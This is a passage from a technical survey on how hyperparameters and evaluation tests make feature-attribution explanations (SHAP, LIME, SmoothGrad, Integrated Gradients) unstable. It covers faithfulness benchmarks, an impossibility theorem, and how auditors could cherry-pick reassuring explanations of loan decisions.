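Bansal and colleagues also compared maps at σ = 0.2 with maps at 0.1 and 0.3, and again found large changes for the ordinary networks. The average rank correlation was 2.5 times as high for the robust GoogLeNet as for the ordinary one.

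A simple test of patch size used a tennis ball on a black image 224 pixels wide. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels produced blank maps, because enough of the ball stayed visible for the network to recognise it. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the patch and became larger than the ball. A 53-pixel patch covers part of the small ball whenever its centre is within 26 pixels of it, so the highlighted area can be up to 71 pixels wide.

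In the skin clinic's audit, a small patch might miss the ruler, as in the earlier example of redundant markings, while a large one might spread the ruler's score over the mole next to it. The auditor would need to know the size of the important object before choosing the patch, but the purpose of the test is to find that object. In a photograph of a white fence, even a 53-pixel patch gave an almost blank map.

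Changing the patch by a single pixel had little effect on the pictures overall, but it had more effect on how well they located the main object. For ResNet-50, the average localisation error was 0.46, and the error for a single photograph typically varied by 0.12 between patch sizes of 52, 53 and 54. (The next section asks how far such accuracy scores can be trusted.)

**Search steps.** Meaningful Perturbation runs 300 search steps by default. Bansal and colleagues compared this with 10, 150 and 450 steps. The search settled within about ten steps on the robust networks but could keep fluctuating on the ordinary ones. For a photograph of a couch, the ordinary ResNet-50's map looked stable at step 209, noisy at steps 289 and 309, stable again at step 379 and noisy at step 449. Two auditors could therefore stop at different but reasonable steps and publish quite different maps.

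Increasing the blur radius, which determines this method's fill value, from 5 to 30 made maps more scattered for the ordinary ResNet-50 but smoother for the robust one. A rule of thumb learned on one network could therefore fail on the other.

### What averages hide

Bansal and colleagues also asked which settings most affected the average accuracy score over all the photographs. For LIME, the number of superpixels affected this average far more than the random seed did. On the insertion test, which restores pixels in order of their scores, changing the number of superpixels made the average score vary 130 times as much as changing the seed did.

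The choice of seed affects individual explanations. In the table, LIME's maps for the ordinary networks had an average similarity below 0.6 when the seed changed. The insertion score for a single photograph also varied by about 0.04 between seeds. The score rises for some photographs and falls for others, so these changes largely cancel in the average. If they are independent, the average over 1,735 photographs varies by only about 0.04/√1735, or 0.001. Changing the number of superpixels tends to move many photographs' scores in the same direction, so its effect remains in the average.

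A provider could therefore truthfully report that its explanation method has the same average accuracy under every seed. That would be little help to a refused applicant, who receives only one explanation.

Smoothing can also hide differences between models. Bansal and colleagues applied SmoothGrad to the ordinary ResNet-50 and compared the results with the robust version's raw gradient maps, leaving both networks unchanged. The similarity rose steadily with the number of noisy copies, to as much as 1.4 times its starting value. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it works backwards through the network, raised the similarity from 0.239 to 0.377.

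Ye and Farnia counted similarity between smoothed maps as a benefit, but they had reason to expect their two networks to behave alike. Here, smoothing also made the maps more similar for two networks that behave very differently. If a bank offers similar smoothed maps as evidence that its retrained model works like the old one, an auditor should ask for the raw maps too.

### Why adversarial training steadies some maps

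In adversarial training, an algorithm repeatedly looks for the small change to each photograph that most worsens the network's answer, and the network then learns from the altered photograph. Bansal and colleagues limited the length of each change to 3, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values.

In the earlier model f = x₁ + 0.2·sin(10·x₂), moving x₂ from 0 to 0.157 raises the output by 0.2. An attacker would exploit this ripple, so adversarial training would tend to flatten it, which can steady the gradient. If the ripple disappeared, the model would become f = x₁, a weighted sum with the same gradient everywhere, so adding noise to the input would not change its gradient map. Real robust networks are not this simple, but adversarial training still favours broad trends over fine ripples. Steadier gradients also help Meaningful Perturbation, because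 its search follows them.

Covering part of a photograph can be a much larger change than those the robust networks were trained on. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the covered pixels differ from grey by 0.3 in each colour, greying out a 5×5-pixel patch changes the image by an L2 distance of 2.6, just inside the training limit of 3. A 29×29 patch changes it by 15. LIME makes even larger changes because it greys out many superpixels at once, each covering about 1,000 pixels when the image is divided into 50.

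Adversarial training does little to make the network respond smoothly to changes of that size. This fits Bansal and colleagues' explanation and most of their results. Under large changes in patch size, maps for the robust ResNet-50 were less consistent than those for the ordinary one. With LIME, the robust networks did better on structural similarity but not consistently on the other two measures. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy, from 69% to 51% for GoogLeNet, so few providers would accept it just to get steadier heatmaps.

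### Running SHAP again

Results from 2020 image networks are a weak guide to loan decisions. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, studied tables of personal data, including 988 German loan applicants and 45,000 borrowers from the Give Me Some Credit dataset. They first measured sensitivity to a setting by running SHAP five times on the same trained model, each time drawing a new set of 100 people as background data. They then measured sensitivity to the model by retraining it with different seeds while keeping the SHAP settings fixed.

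Retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than redrawing the background data did on the two smaller datasets, but less on the two larger ones. This is probably because models trained on only a few hundred people differ more from one training run to the next. The two effects weren't perfectly separated, because SHAP also samples groups of features at random and the software's seed did not fully control that step.

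The table shows the effect of rerunning SHAP on one fixed model, an FT-Transformer, which is a transformer network for tabular data.

| Dataset | People whose top feature changed at least once in five runs | Pairs of runs with different top features | Pairs of runs with different top-3 sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 8.1% | 4.4% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 11.4% | 5.9% | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 67.7% | 42.9% | 49% |

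For about two-thirds of the borrowers in Give Me Some Credit, the main reason given for the prediction changed between runs. Yet Hwang and colleagues found that the straight-line distance between the lists of scores exceeded their threshold for a large difference in almost no pair of runs. A tiny change can reverse the order of nearly tied scores, as with postcode and income under setting B.

The opening example is an applicant whom the model rated a bad credit risk with 94% probability. In one run, the top three reasons were the loan amount, existing credits and the length of the loan. In another, they were savings, current account status and credit history. Across five runs, existing credits ranked anywhere from second to eleventh. This applicant is an extreme case. For the median German applicant, three features each reached the top three in at least four of the five runs. Confident predictions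 did not always have stable explanations, and in the Give Me Some Credit data, some models' explanations varied more for confident predictions than for uncertain ones.

Using more background data makes explanations more consistent between runs but takes more computing time. In Give Me Some Credit, using 1,600 people instead of 100 reduced the share of run pairs with different top-3 sets from 49% to 19%. For the diabetes data, using all 313 training examples brought that share close to zero. But datasets with many features remain difficult. On a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features, 34% to 38% of run pairs with 100 background examples had different top features, and about 80% had different top-3 sets.

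Replacing the background data with the centres of 100 clusters gives stable results with less computation. Repeated runs then agree closely, but their results can differ from those based on all the training data. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top-3 feature set differed from the full-data set in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for ordinary random samples. Hwang and colleagues point out that the compressed data define a different target, so this isn't simply an estimation error. An auditor therefore can't treat stability across runs as evidence that the SHAP values reflect a comparison with the full training data.

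The fixed seed in the Sepsis ImmunoScore has a similar limitation. It ensures that the same patient gets the same SHAP values every time, but it can't show whether another seed would have ranked a different measurement first.

### How far apart different methods are

The size of these changes can be compared with the disagreement between methods. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, on the same predictions. They used enough samples that adding more made little difference, which removes most of the random error described above.

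For a neural network trained on seven facts about defendants, ten of the fifteen pairs of explanation methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. For a news classifier, most pairs of methods ranked fewer than 10% of the top eleven words in the same position. For photographs, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients had a rank correlation of 0.001 across pixels, while LIME and Kernel SHAP reached 0.90. Sarpong and Commey report a median correlation below 0.5 across the whole study.

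These studies use different measures and models, so we can't compare exactly how much explanations change when a setting changes and when the method changes. But in bad cases, rerunning one method with a different setting can change the main reason given for a decision, which is as serious as most disagreements between methods.

Agreement between methods also depends on whether they share settings. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed well on photographs when both scored the same superpixels. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), however, their rank correlation was −0.137 on a network that detects cyberattacks. DeepLIFT compares a network's internal activity with its activity on a reference input. Its scores had correlations above 0.91 with those of Integrated Gradients on three datasets when both methods used the same rule for choosing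 the reference. The paper treats this agreement as a sign of matching configurations, not as independent evidence that the scores are correct. The same caution applies when SmoothGrad and C-LIME agree using the same σ.

People have no settled way to resolve conflicts between explanations. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of answers the practitioners either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do. They chose Kernel SHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements that included it.

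### Transformers and language models

No one seems to have fully repeated the 2020 sweeps on vision transformers. In the closest recent study, *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) applied thirteen attribution methods to eight image networks but kept the methods' settings fixed. It measured how much each map changed when the input changed slightly, so lower scores mean steadier maps. SmoothGrad averaged 0.24 on ResNet-50 and 0.70 on ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, while the raw gradient averaged 0.77 and 2.69 on the same two networks.

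If gradients vary more between nearby inputs, SmoothGrad probably needs more noisy copies to reach the same precision, so a sample size tested on ResNet-50 may well be too small for a vision transformer. Advice about which method to use may not carry over from one network to another either. When Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by how well they located objects, the average correlation between two networks' rankings was only 0.35.

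Language models have additional settings for generating text, such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next word. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) varied these settings and measured the change in several scores for the quality of word attributions. The scores for HETA, the paper's own method, changed by less than 1%, while those for existing methods varied markedly. These are average quality scores, so they don't measure how much the attributions for a single text changed.

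Other recent work on language models concerns changes in the model more than changes in the settings. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) starts from the finding that training the same transformer again on the same data can lead to very different explanations, and examines how this depends on the task and the context of a word. In *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025), attribution methods were biased towards certain words or positions in a text, and the bias depended on the method, the type of model and the random seed. An auditor could mistake such a bias for something the model had learned about applicants.

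Some explanations stay stable when a setting changes. In *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, Šarčević and Frid (2026) trained networks to detect depression from the brain recordings of 140 people. The ranking of the 19 electrodes by Integrated Gradients stayed much the same under two baselines, a zero signal and random noise. But the recordings had been rescaled to a mean of zero, so both baselines were centred on the same value. The rankings were also based on scores averaged over time, patients and five trained networks. Šarčević and Frid had first tried to identify which moments in a recording mattered, but those attributions were too unstable across patients and networks to interpret.

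## Whether faithfulness tests can identify the right setting

If changing a setting can change the main reason given for a refusal, one way to choose a setting is to try them all, score each explanation for faithfulness and keep the setting that scores best. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) takes this approach. Nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because there is no known correct attribution to compare with. The usual substitute is to remove the features an attribution ranks highest and see how the output changes.

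### Deletion and insertion

Suppose an attribution ranks the features from u₁, with the highest score, to u_d, with the lowest. Write Π(x, S) for the input x after fill values have replaced the features in group S. Picard and colleagues define the two standard tests as

Deletion = Σᵢ f(Π(x, {u₁, …, uᵢ})),

Insertion = Σᵢ f(Π(x, {uᵢ₊₁, …, u_d})),

with i running from 1 to d. Deletion starts from the real input and fills the top-ranked features first. A good attribution should make the output fall early, so a low total is better. Insertion starts from an input made only of fill and restores the top-ranked features first, so a high total is better. For photographs, researchers usually remove pixels in batches and report the area under the curve.

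Both formulas contain Π, so neither test can run without a fill value. Take the model

f = x₁ + 2·x₂

at the input (4, 1), where the output is 6. The plain gradient is (1, 2) and ranks x₂ first. Gradient times input is (4, 2) and ranks x₁ first. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 4, and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 2. If removal instead means lowering a feature by 0.5, the drops are 0.5 and 1.

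| How the test removes a feature | Ranking | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets it to zero | x₁ first (gradient times input) | 2 | 10 |
| Sets it to zero | x₂ first (plain gradient) | 4 | 8 |
| Lowers it by 0.5 | x₁ first (gradient times input) | 10 | 11 |
| Lowers it by 0.5 | x₂ first (plain gradient) | 9.5 | 11.5 |

Gradient times input scores best on both tests with the zero fill, and the plain gradient scores best on both with the other fill. In any linear model, changing feature i from xᵢ to rᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), where wᵢ is the feature's weight. Integrated Gradients with baseline r gives feature i exactly this score, so it gets the best possible result whenever its baseline equals the test's fill.

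This makes the test circular for the loan model. Write the refusal score as 2x₂ − x₁, so that the refused applicant at (1, 1) scores 1. With the baseline (0, 0), the protected feature x₂ ranks as the main reason for refusal. With (2, 1), income ranks first and the protected feature gets zero. A lower deletion total is better, and each explanation wins when the fill matches its own baseline. The totals for the first and second explanations are −1 and 2 when the fill is (0, 0), and 1 and 0 when it is (2, 1). An auditor who doesn't know which baseline to use therefore can't settle the question with this test, because choosing the fill raises the same question.

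Picard and colleagues prove two propositions about which methods minimise the deletion score for linear models. With a zero fill, the best methods are gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE, which all order features by wᵢxᵢ. With a fill that perturbs each removed feature with uniform noise, the best methods are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. The second proposition needs a change of sign. As printed, it adds noise between 0 and 1, which raises the average output when a weight is positive, so the best order is the reverse of the gradient's. The result holds if the noise is subtracted, as in the table, which lowers each feature by 0.5 on average. With noise centred on zero, the average output of a linear model never changes, so every ranking gets the same score.

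### Rankings on real networks

Picard and colleagues ran the deletion test on a ResNet-50 with more than 15 attribution methods, over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 11 fills. The fills included random noise, single colours, shuffled pixels and scrambled versions of the picture's frequencies. The ranking of methods changed with the fill, both on the ResNet-50 and on a vision transformer.

Insertion gave much steadier rankings on the ResNet-50, but probably for a bad reason. By the team's distance measure, about 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, while about 80% of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly ordinary. Insertion starts with an image that is all fill, and the network confidently assigned many of these meaningless images to a class. An attribution method that gets the network out of this state in a few steps scores well with almost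 any fill. Its score may depend more on how the network handles strange images than on what the network relied on in the photograph.

Their remedy is the model-specific fill described earlier, an image for which the network's second-to-last layer outputs zeros. To keep the image plausible, they fix the strength of each spatial frequency at the dataset's average and adjust only where the patterns fall. The resulting images differed greatly across nine networks, which supports their view that no single image is empty for every model. A better fill makes the test less erratic, but it doesn't prove that the attribution with the best score is right. In a linear model, the layer before the output is the input itself, so the rule fills every feature with zero. Recoding the protected feature in the bank's database would then change which attribution scores best.

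A deletion test also has settings other than the fill. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) varied the number of pixels removed at each step, the fill, and whether to normalise the attribution scores. They used only values common in published work, which gave 18 versions of the test. On 500 chest X-rays from PneumoniaMNIST, choosing the version let them make layer-wise relevance propagation, the plain gradient or Kernel SHAP come first. On ImageNet photographs, the plain gradient came first in all the comparisons they reported, though sometimes by a small margin. They suggest ranking the methods under every version and averaging the ranks, which leaves less room for manipulation but still requires someone to choose which versions to include.

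Localisation scores measure whether the highlighted pixels fall on the main object. They usually have at most one setting, so Wickstrøm and colleagues consider them harder to manipulate. But if the skin clinic's network relies on the ruler, a faithful map highlights the ruler and gets a bad score.

### Combining the two tests

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff are more optimistic in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (2024). They built 40 versions of the test from five fills, four region sizes and two differently trained ResNet-50s, then used each version to rank six attribution methods and a random ordering on 100 photographs. The 40 versions gave 17 different rankings when the most important regions were removed first, and 23 when the least important were removed first. Removing the least important regions first passes through the same images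 as insertion, in reverse.

In one comparison of three attribution methods, removed image regions were filled in from random training images. Integrated Gradients ranked best when the most important regions were removed first, but worst when the least important were removed first. When a diffusion model filled the gaps instead, both results reversed.

Their explanation starts from the average score R of a random ordering. If removing random regions already ruins the output, R is low, and a good attribution has little room to do better on deletion. If random removal hardly matters, R is high and there is little room on insertion. The improvements over random are R − Deletion and Insertion − R. Adding them cancels R and leaves

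SRG = Insertion − Deletion,

which Blücher and colleagues call the symmetric relevance gain. It produced only 7 rankings across the 40 versions, and the remaining disagreements involved neighbouring or low-ranked methods. For layer-wise relevance propagation, the variance of the score across versions was 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the two one-sided scores.

Picard and colleagues then tried SRG with 10 fills and 12 attribution methods, and found it about as unstable as deletion and insertion. They think Blücher and colleagues missed this because the fills Blücher's group used removed too little information. The small linear example also suggests that SRG can't solve the whole problem, because it cancels the score of a random ordering but the fill still determines how much each feature's removal matters. In that example, gradient times input beats the plain gradient by 8 to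 4 with the zero fill, but loses by 1 to 2 when removal lowers each feature by 0.5.

Blücher and colleagues' results show how much it helps to compute an explanation with the same fill as the test. They computed Shapley values with four fills and scored each version using the same four. The matching version came first in three of the four tests and a very close second in the other. When the test filled gaps from the surrounding pixels, the matching Shapley values scored 0.47 and the worst mismatched ones scored 0.40, still above the 0.35 of the best method that wasn't based on removal. A large difference between methods can therefore remain despite a mismatch, though smaller differences between settings may not.

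This affects studies that use SRG to choose settings. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024) scores many combinations of settings on three image networks, but it always replaces removed pixels with the image's mean pixel value, so its ranking of them depends partly on that replacement value.

### Retraining after removal

ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain, deals with strange inputs by making them ordinary. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the procedure, which has three steps:

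1. Compute attributions for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring share of pixels in each image with a fill.
3. Train a new network on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

The more accuracy falls, the better the attribution scores. The original study trained five networks for each method at each share of pixels, so the test requires a lot of computation.

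The retrained network has seen filled images in training, so they are no longer out-of-distribution, but it is a different network from the one being explained. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR reveals more about which features matter in the dataset than about the particular model. Suppose the bank's model uses a postcode marker, and a language marker carries the same information. If the postcode is removed, a retrained model could use language instead and lose no accuracy. ROAR would then give a poor score to an attribution that had correctly identified postcode. The 2018 paper acknowledges that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is removed.

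ROAR also gives better scores to blurry maps. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each picture in a collection of bird photographs without using any attribution. The retrained network was still 71% accurate when they removed scattered random pixels, but only 28% accurate when they removed a single random rectangle of the same area. The rectangle therefore scores far better as an explanation under ROAR, although neither pattern contains any information about a model.

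They then blurred finished attribution maps and ran the test again. Blurring improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons using ROAR and in 78 of 81 using ROAD, a variant that *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* proposes. Blurring can't add information about the network, because it uses only the map. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already found that, after smoothing, its own maps performed as well on ROAR as those from smoother methods.

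An auditor using ROAR to choose a noise level or patch size would therefore tend to pick the setting that gives the smoothest map. ROAR is better suited to studying the data. If accuracy stays high after certain features are removed, the remaining features contain enough information for the task, but the audited model may still have used the removed ones.

### Randomising the model

An explanation of a model should change if the model changes completely. Adebayo and colleagues turned this idea into two checks in 2018, and Picard and colleagues summarise them. One check gradually replaces the network's learned weights with random ones. The other trains a network on random labels, so that it can't learn anything real about the classes. If the attribution maps hardly change, they depend on the image and not on what the network learned.

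These checks have settings too, and Wickstrøm and colleagues cite later studies in which the results depended on how researchers normalised the maps, ordered the layers for randomisation and measured similarity.

In the loan model, s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the result of a weight-randomisation test depends on how the explanations are compared. For the applicant at (1, 1), the baseline (2, 1) gives income a score of −w₁ and the protected feature a score of 0. Randomising the weights changes the first score but never the second. The explanation would pass if raw scores were compared, because income's score changes, but fail if rankings by size were compared, because income always ranks first. The most useful test for an audit would compare only the protected feature's scores, because a score that stays at zero for every set of weights can't be evidence that the real model ignores the feature.

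Randomisation can therefore rule out settings that make an attribution insensitive to the model, but it can't choose among the rest. With the baseline (0, 0), the scores are w₁ and w₂, and with (−5, 0) they are 6w₁ and w₂. Both baselines pass because the scores depend on the weights in each case. For the bank's actual weights of 1 and −2, however, the protected feature ranks first by magnitude with the first baseline, and income ranks first with the second.

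### Models with known answers

Some researchers build the model themselves so that they know which features a correct attribution should highlight. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) set the weights of 14 networks by hand so that each detects one chemical pattern in a molecule. The networks made no errors on millions of real molecules. Because the rule is known, when an attribution ranks other atoms above the pattern's atoms, the error comes from the attribution method, not from a shortcut in the model.

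The test also has an unusually good baseline. In these networks, an atom whose features are all zero neither sends nor receives messages, so setting its features to zero amounts to removing it. Even so, how well Integrated Gradients worked depended on how the network was built. Matuszek and colleagues built each detector with two versions of the final step, which combines evidence from all the atoms. When the step took the maximum, Integrated Gradients ranked the pattern's atoms above all others in every test molecule for only 1 of the 14 patterns, compared with 11 when the step used a smoother formula for the same logical rule. Both versions detect the patterns perfectly, but the maximum passes gradients back poorly.

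A setting that fails on this benchmark has failed on at least one real model, and researchers can find out why. Success is harder to generalize, because changing only the final step changed the result. Matuszek and colleagues don't claim that the failures they found are common in other types of graph network. The benchmark's known answer only lists the relevant atoms, so it can't be used to check whether the sizes or signs of the scores are right.

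*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) provides synthetic images in which an evaluator can remove whole parts of an object without leaving a grey patch. The evaluator can then compare a part's attribution with the effect of removing it.

Known-answer tests still require a decision about what counts as a correct answer. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that predicts a target y from two measurements. The first is y plus noise and the second is the noise alone, so subtracting the second from the first recovers y exactly. The second measurement has no statistical relationship with y, but deletion tests count it as important because removing it makes the predictions worse.

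Wilming and colleagues treat this as an error because they define an important feature as one associated with the target. But the deletion test is right for an auditor who wants to know what the model's output depends on. Wilming and colleagues also observe that faithfulness scores can be seen as explanation methods, which is consistent with the circularity in the loan example.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

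Better tests can't remove every obstacle. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a limit on what anyone can infer from methods that are both complete and linear. A method is linear in their sense if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions.

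Take a feature j, its value x_j for one applicant, and a radius δ. The user wants to distinguish between two ways the output might behave as the feature moves between x_j − δ and x_j + δ while the other features stay fixed. It might stay level or rise, for example. The user sees only the attribution and applies any decision rule, possibly a random one. Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct decision over all models with the first behaviour. Sensitivity is the lowest probability of a correct decision over all models with the second. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

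specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin already achieves 1.

The theorem assumes that the feature can take a continuous range of values extending beyond the radius on both sides, and that the baseline or background data has some chance of falling in that outer range. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes the functions that follow either behaviour within the radius and consist of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this when the behaviours are simple, but linear models don't.

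A model with one feature shows why the result holds. If the feature is a deprivation index, with the applicant at 6 and the baseline at 0, completeness makes the attribution f(6) − f(0), where f is the risk score. If the score rises from 0 at the baseline to 0.5 and is flat around 6, the attribution is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if the score starts at 0 and is still rising steeply as it passes 0.5 at 6. But if the score starts at 0.5, dips, and then has the same steep rise through 0.5 at 6, the attribution is 0. The attribution depends on the model's output at the baseline, which can take almost any value regardless of how the model behaves near the applicant. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any local behaviour and any attribution value, some model in the class has both.

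This is a worst-case result, so an auditor who knows that a model is close to linear can do better than guess from its SHAP values. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both of the theorem's axioms, and the theorem limits what a user can conclude from their scores. Sarpong and Commey instead summarise it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The theorem also doesn't cover a protected feature recorded as 0 or 1, because such a column has no values in between.

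*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different result, that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete all at once when the features are strongly correlated. The result concerns equally accurate models that rely on different features, so it applies even if everyone agrees on the settings.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether attributions are more reliable on ordinary trained networks than in the worst case. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used attributions to predict how the output would respond when one feature moved by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its mean, but Bilodeau and colleagues say a user couldn't have known this in advance. Gradients, SmoothGrad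 and LIME were sometimes much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

### Asking a narrower question

The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient because the gradient isn't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that an auditor can always use it to determine whether the output is sensitive to a feature within a small enough radius. That won't help with the saturated risk score, where the important changes are several missed payments away.

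For larger changes, they suggest querying the model directly. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether raising one feature by up to δ ever changes the output by at least ε. Suppose also that the output can't change faster than L per unit of the feature. The auditor tries n random values in that range and concludes that the feature matters if the output moves. This never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

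1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

Suppose an auditor raises the deprivation index by up to 2 points and wants to detect a change of 0.05 in the score. If the auditor knows that the score can't change by more than 0.5 per point, 50 queries give a 99.5% chance of detecting it.

Someone has to supply L, which is hard to establish for a large network. The number of queries also grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. In one of Bilodeau and colleagues' examples, testing ten pixels of a watermark with over 90% sensitivity takes about 20,000 queries. For a single protected feature recorded as 0 or 1, as in the loan example, two queries are enough.

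## How far an auditor can select a reassuring explanation

Only someone who can run the model can settle the question with two queries. Most readers of an audit see one attribution, computed with settings that someone else chose, perhaps because those settings made the protected feature look harmless.

### The selection problem

For a fixed model and one decision x, let 𝓗 be the set of defensible settings, meaning those a competent practitioner could justify by published practice without reference to the result. Let a(x, H) be the protected feature's score under setting H, and let r(x, H) be its rank when the features are ordered by the size of their scores. The selection problem is to find the smallest and largest values of |a(x, H)| and r(x, H) over all H in 𝓗.

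For a whole audit, someone must first define a reassuring explanation, for example as one in which the protected feature ranks outside the top three. Then

R = the share of decisions for which at least one setting in 𝓗 is reassuring.

Let F(H) be the share of decisions for which setting H produces a reassuring explanation. R is never smaller than F(H), and the gap between them is what an auditor gains by choosing the setting separately for each decision instead of using H throughout.

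The loan model s = x₁ − 2x₂ is a small example. In a linear model, SHAP scores each feature as its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the background average. The table shows the refused applicant at (1, 1) with three background datasets, each with an obvious justification.

| Background data | Average income | Share with x₂ = 1 | Score for income | Score for protected feature | Rank of protected feature |
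|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 2 | 0.4 | −1 | −1.2 | 1 |
| Approved applicants | 3 | 0.2 | −2 | −1.6 | 2 |
| Applicants in the same group | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

The protected feature's score ranges in size from 0 to 1.6, and the feature ranks either first or second. Its score is largest when it ranks second, because the approved applicants differ from this one even more in income. A report that gave only the range of scores or only the range of ranks would therefore miss part of the variation.

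Now suppose the bank refused four people with x₂ = 1, whose incomes were 0.5, 1, 1.2 and 1.8. An explanation counts as reassuring if the protected feature doesn't rank first. The explanation is reassuring for one of the four people when the background data is all applicants, for three when it is approved applicants, and for all four when it is applicants from the same group. R is 100%, and the auditor can achieve it with the last setting alone.

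### Four premises

The argument that selection threatens audits has four premises:

1. Many settings are defensible.
2. They give different verdicts on the same decision.
3. No accepted test singles out one of them.
4. The reader sees only the setting that the auditor reports.

If all four hold, an auditor can give a reassuring explanation of a worrying decision without writing anything false.

The first premise depends on what counts as a defence. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) call a decision in a data analysis defensible if the accompanying report could offer a plausible justification for it. They consider two kinds of justification: the resulting model predicts better than a simple alternative, or peers regard the choice as standard practice. An attribution setting doesn't affect the model's predictions, so only the second kind can apply, and standard practice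 permits a lot. Sarpong and Commey describe the zero baseline as the default in many implementations but often pathological. *Playing the network backward* (2026), a comparison of attribution methods, lists SmoothGrad twice, with 15% noise under the label "loc" and 10% under "faith", which suggests that the noise level was chosen separately for localisation and faithfulness. The two versions scored almost the same.

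A standard setting may not suit a particular audit. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) concludes that the right baseline depends on the task and domain. For example, a test for direct discrimination can't use a baseline that matches the applicant on the protected feature. An auditor has the most freedom to choose between settings when the audit's question is vague, such as "explain this refusal".

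Earlier sections established the second premise with worked examples and experiments. But most of those experiments recorded changes in whichever feature ranked first, so they don't measure how often a protected feature can be hidden.

The third premise mostly holds, because faithfulness tests have settings of their own and the impossibility theorem limits what complete, linear methods can reveal about a model's behaviour. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, compare choosing between two explanations to choosing between two ways of clustering the same data, and neither choice has a correct answer. The exception is again a precise question, which can determine the baseline without any test.

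The fourth premise is that readers who have only the attribution can learn very little from it about how the auditor produced it. Bordt and colleagues trained one classifier to detect breast cancer with 96% accuracy and another of the same type on random labels, and the SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) finds that detecting cherry-picking from the explanations alone is infeasible in almost all realistic cases. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) point out that switching to a different explanation technique for some cases might attract attention, because the output may look different. Changing the baseline or noise level keeps the same format, so it would not give readers that clue.

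### How much a search helps

Suppose an auditor has 20 defensible settings, and each has a 0.1 probability of producing a reassuring explanation, independently of the others. The probability that none of them does is 0.9²⁰, or 0.12, so an auditor who tries all 20 has a 0.88 probability of finding at least one reassuring explanation, compared with 0.1 for a single setting.

Settings usually resemble one another, which reduces the probability that at least one gives a reassuring explanation. If each setting has a 0.1 chance of doing so, and the 20 settings form four independent groups of five that always agree internally, the probability falls to 1 − 0.9⁴, or 0.34. If all 20 agree, it is 0.1, the same as for a single setting.

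Differences between decisions have a similar effect. Suppose that in half of all decisions the protected feature is so dominant that no setting hides it, while in the other half each setting hides it with probability 0.2. A single setting still hides the feature with an average probability of 0.1, but a search over all 20 settings finds one that hides it in only 49% of decisions.

Correlation between settings can also help the auditor if the settings fail for different applicants. If a protected feature is 1 for half the applicants and 0 for the rest, a baseline of 1 gives the feature a zero score for the first half, and a baseline of 0 does so for the second. With these two settings, the auditor can get a reassuring explanation for every applicant, compared with 75% of applicants for two independent settings that each work for half.

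In real data, changes in the top feature between SHAP runs are more usually concentrated in some people, presumably those whose top scores are nearly tied, and more reruns would achieve little for the others. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP five times for each person. On German Credit and Diabetes, the feature with the person's largest average score came first in about 96% to 97% of runs. If the exceptions were independent, between 14% and 19% of people would have seen their top feature change at least once, but only 8.1% and 11.4% did. On Give Me Some Credit, the feature with the largest average score came first in 70.2% of runs. Independence would predict a change for 83% of people, but the actual share was 67.7%.

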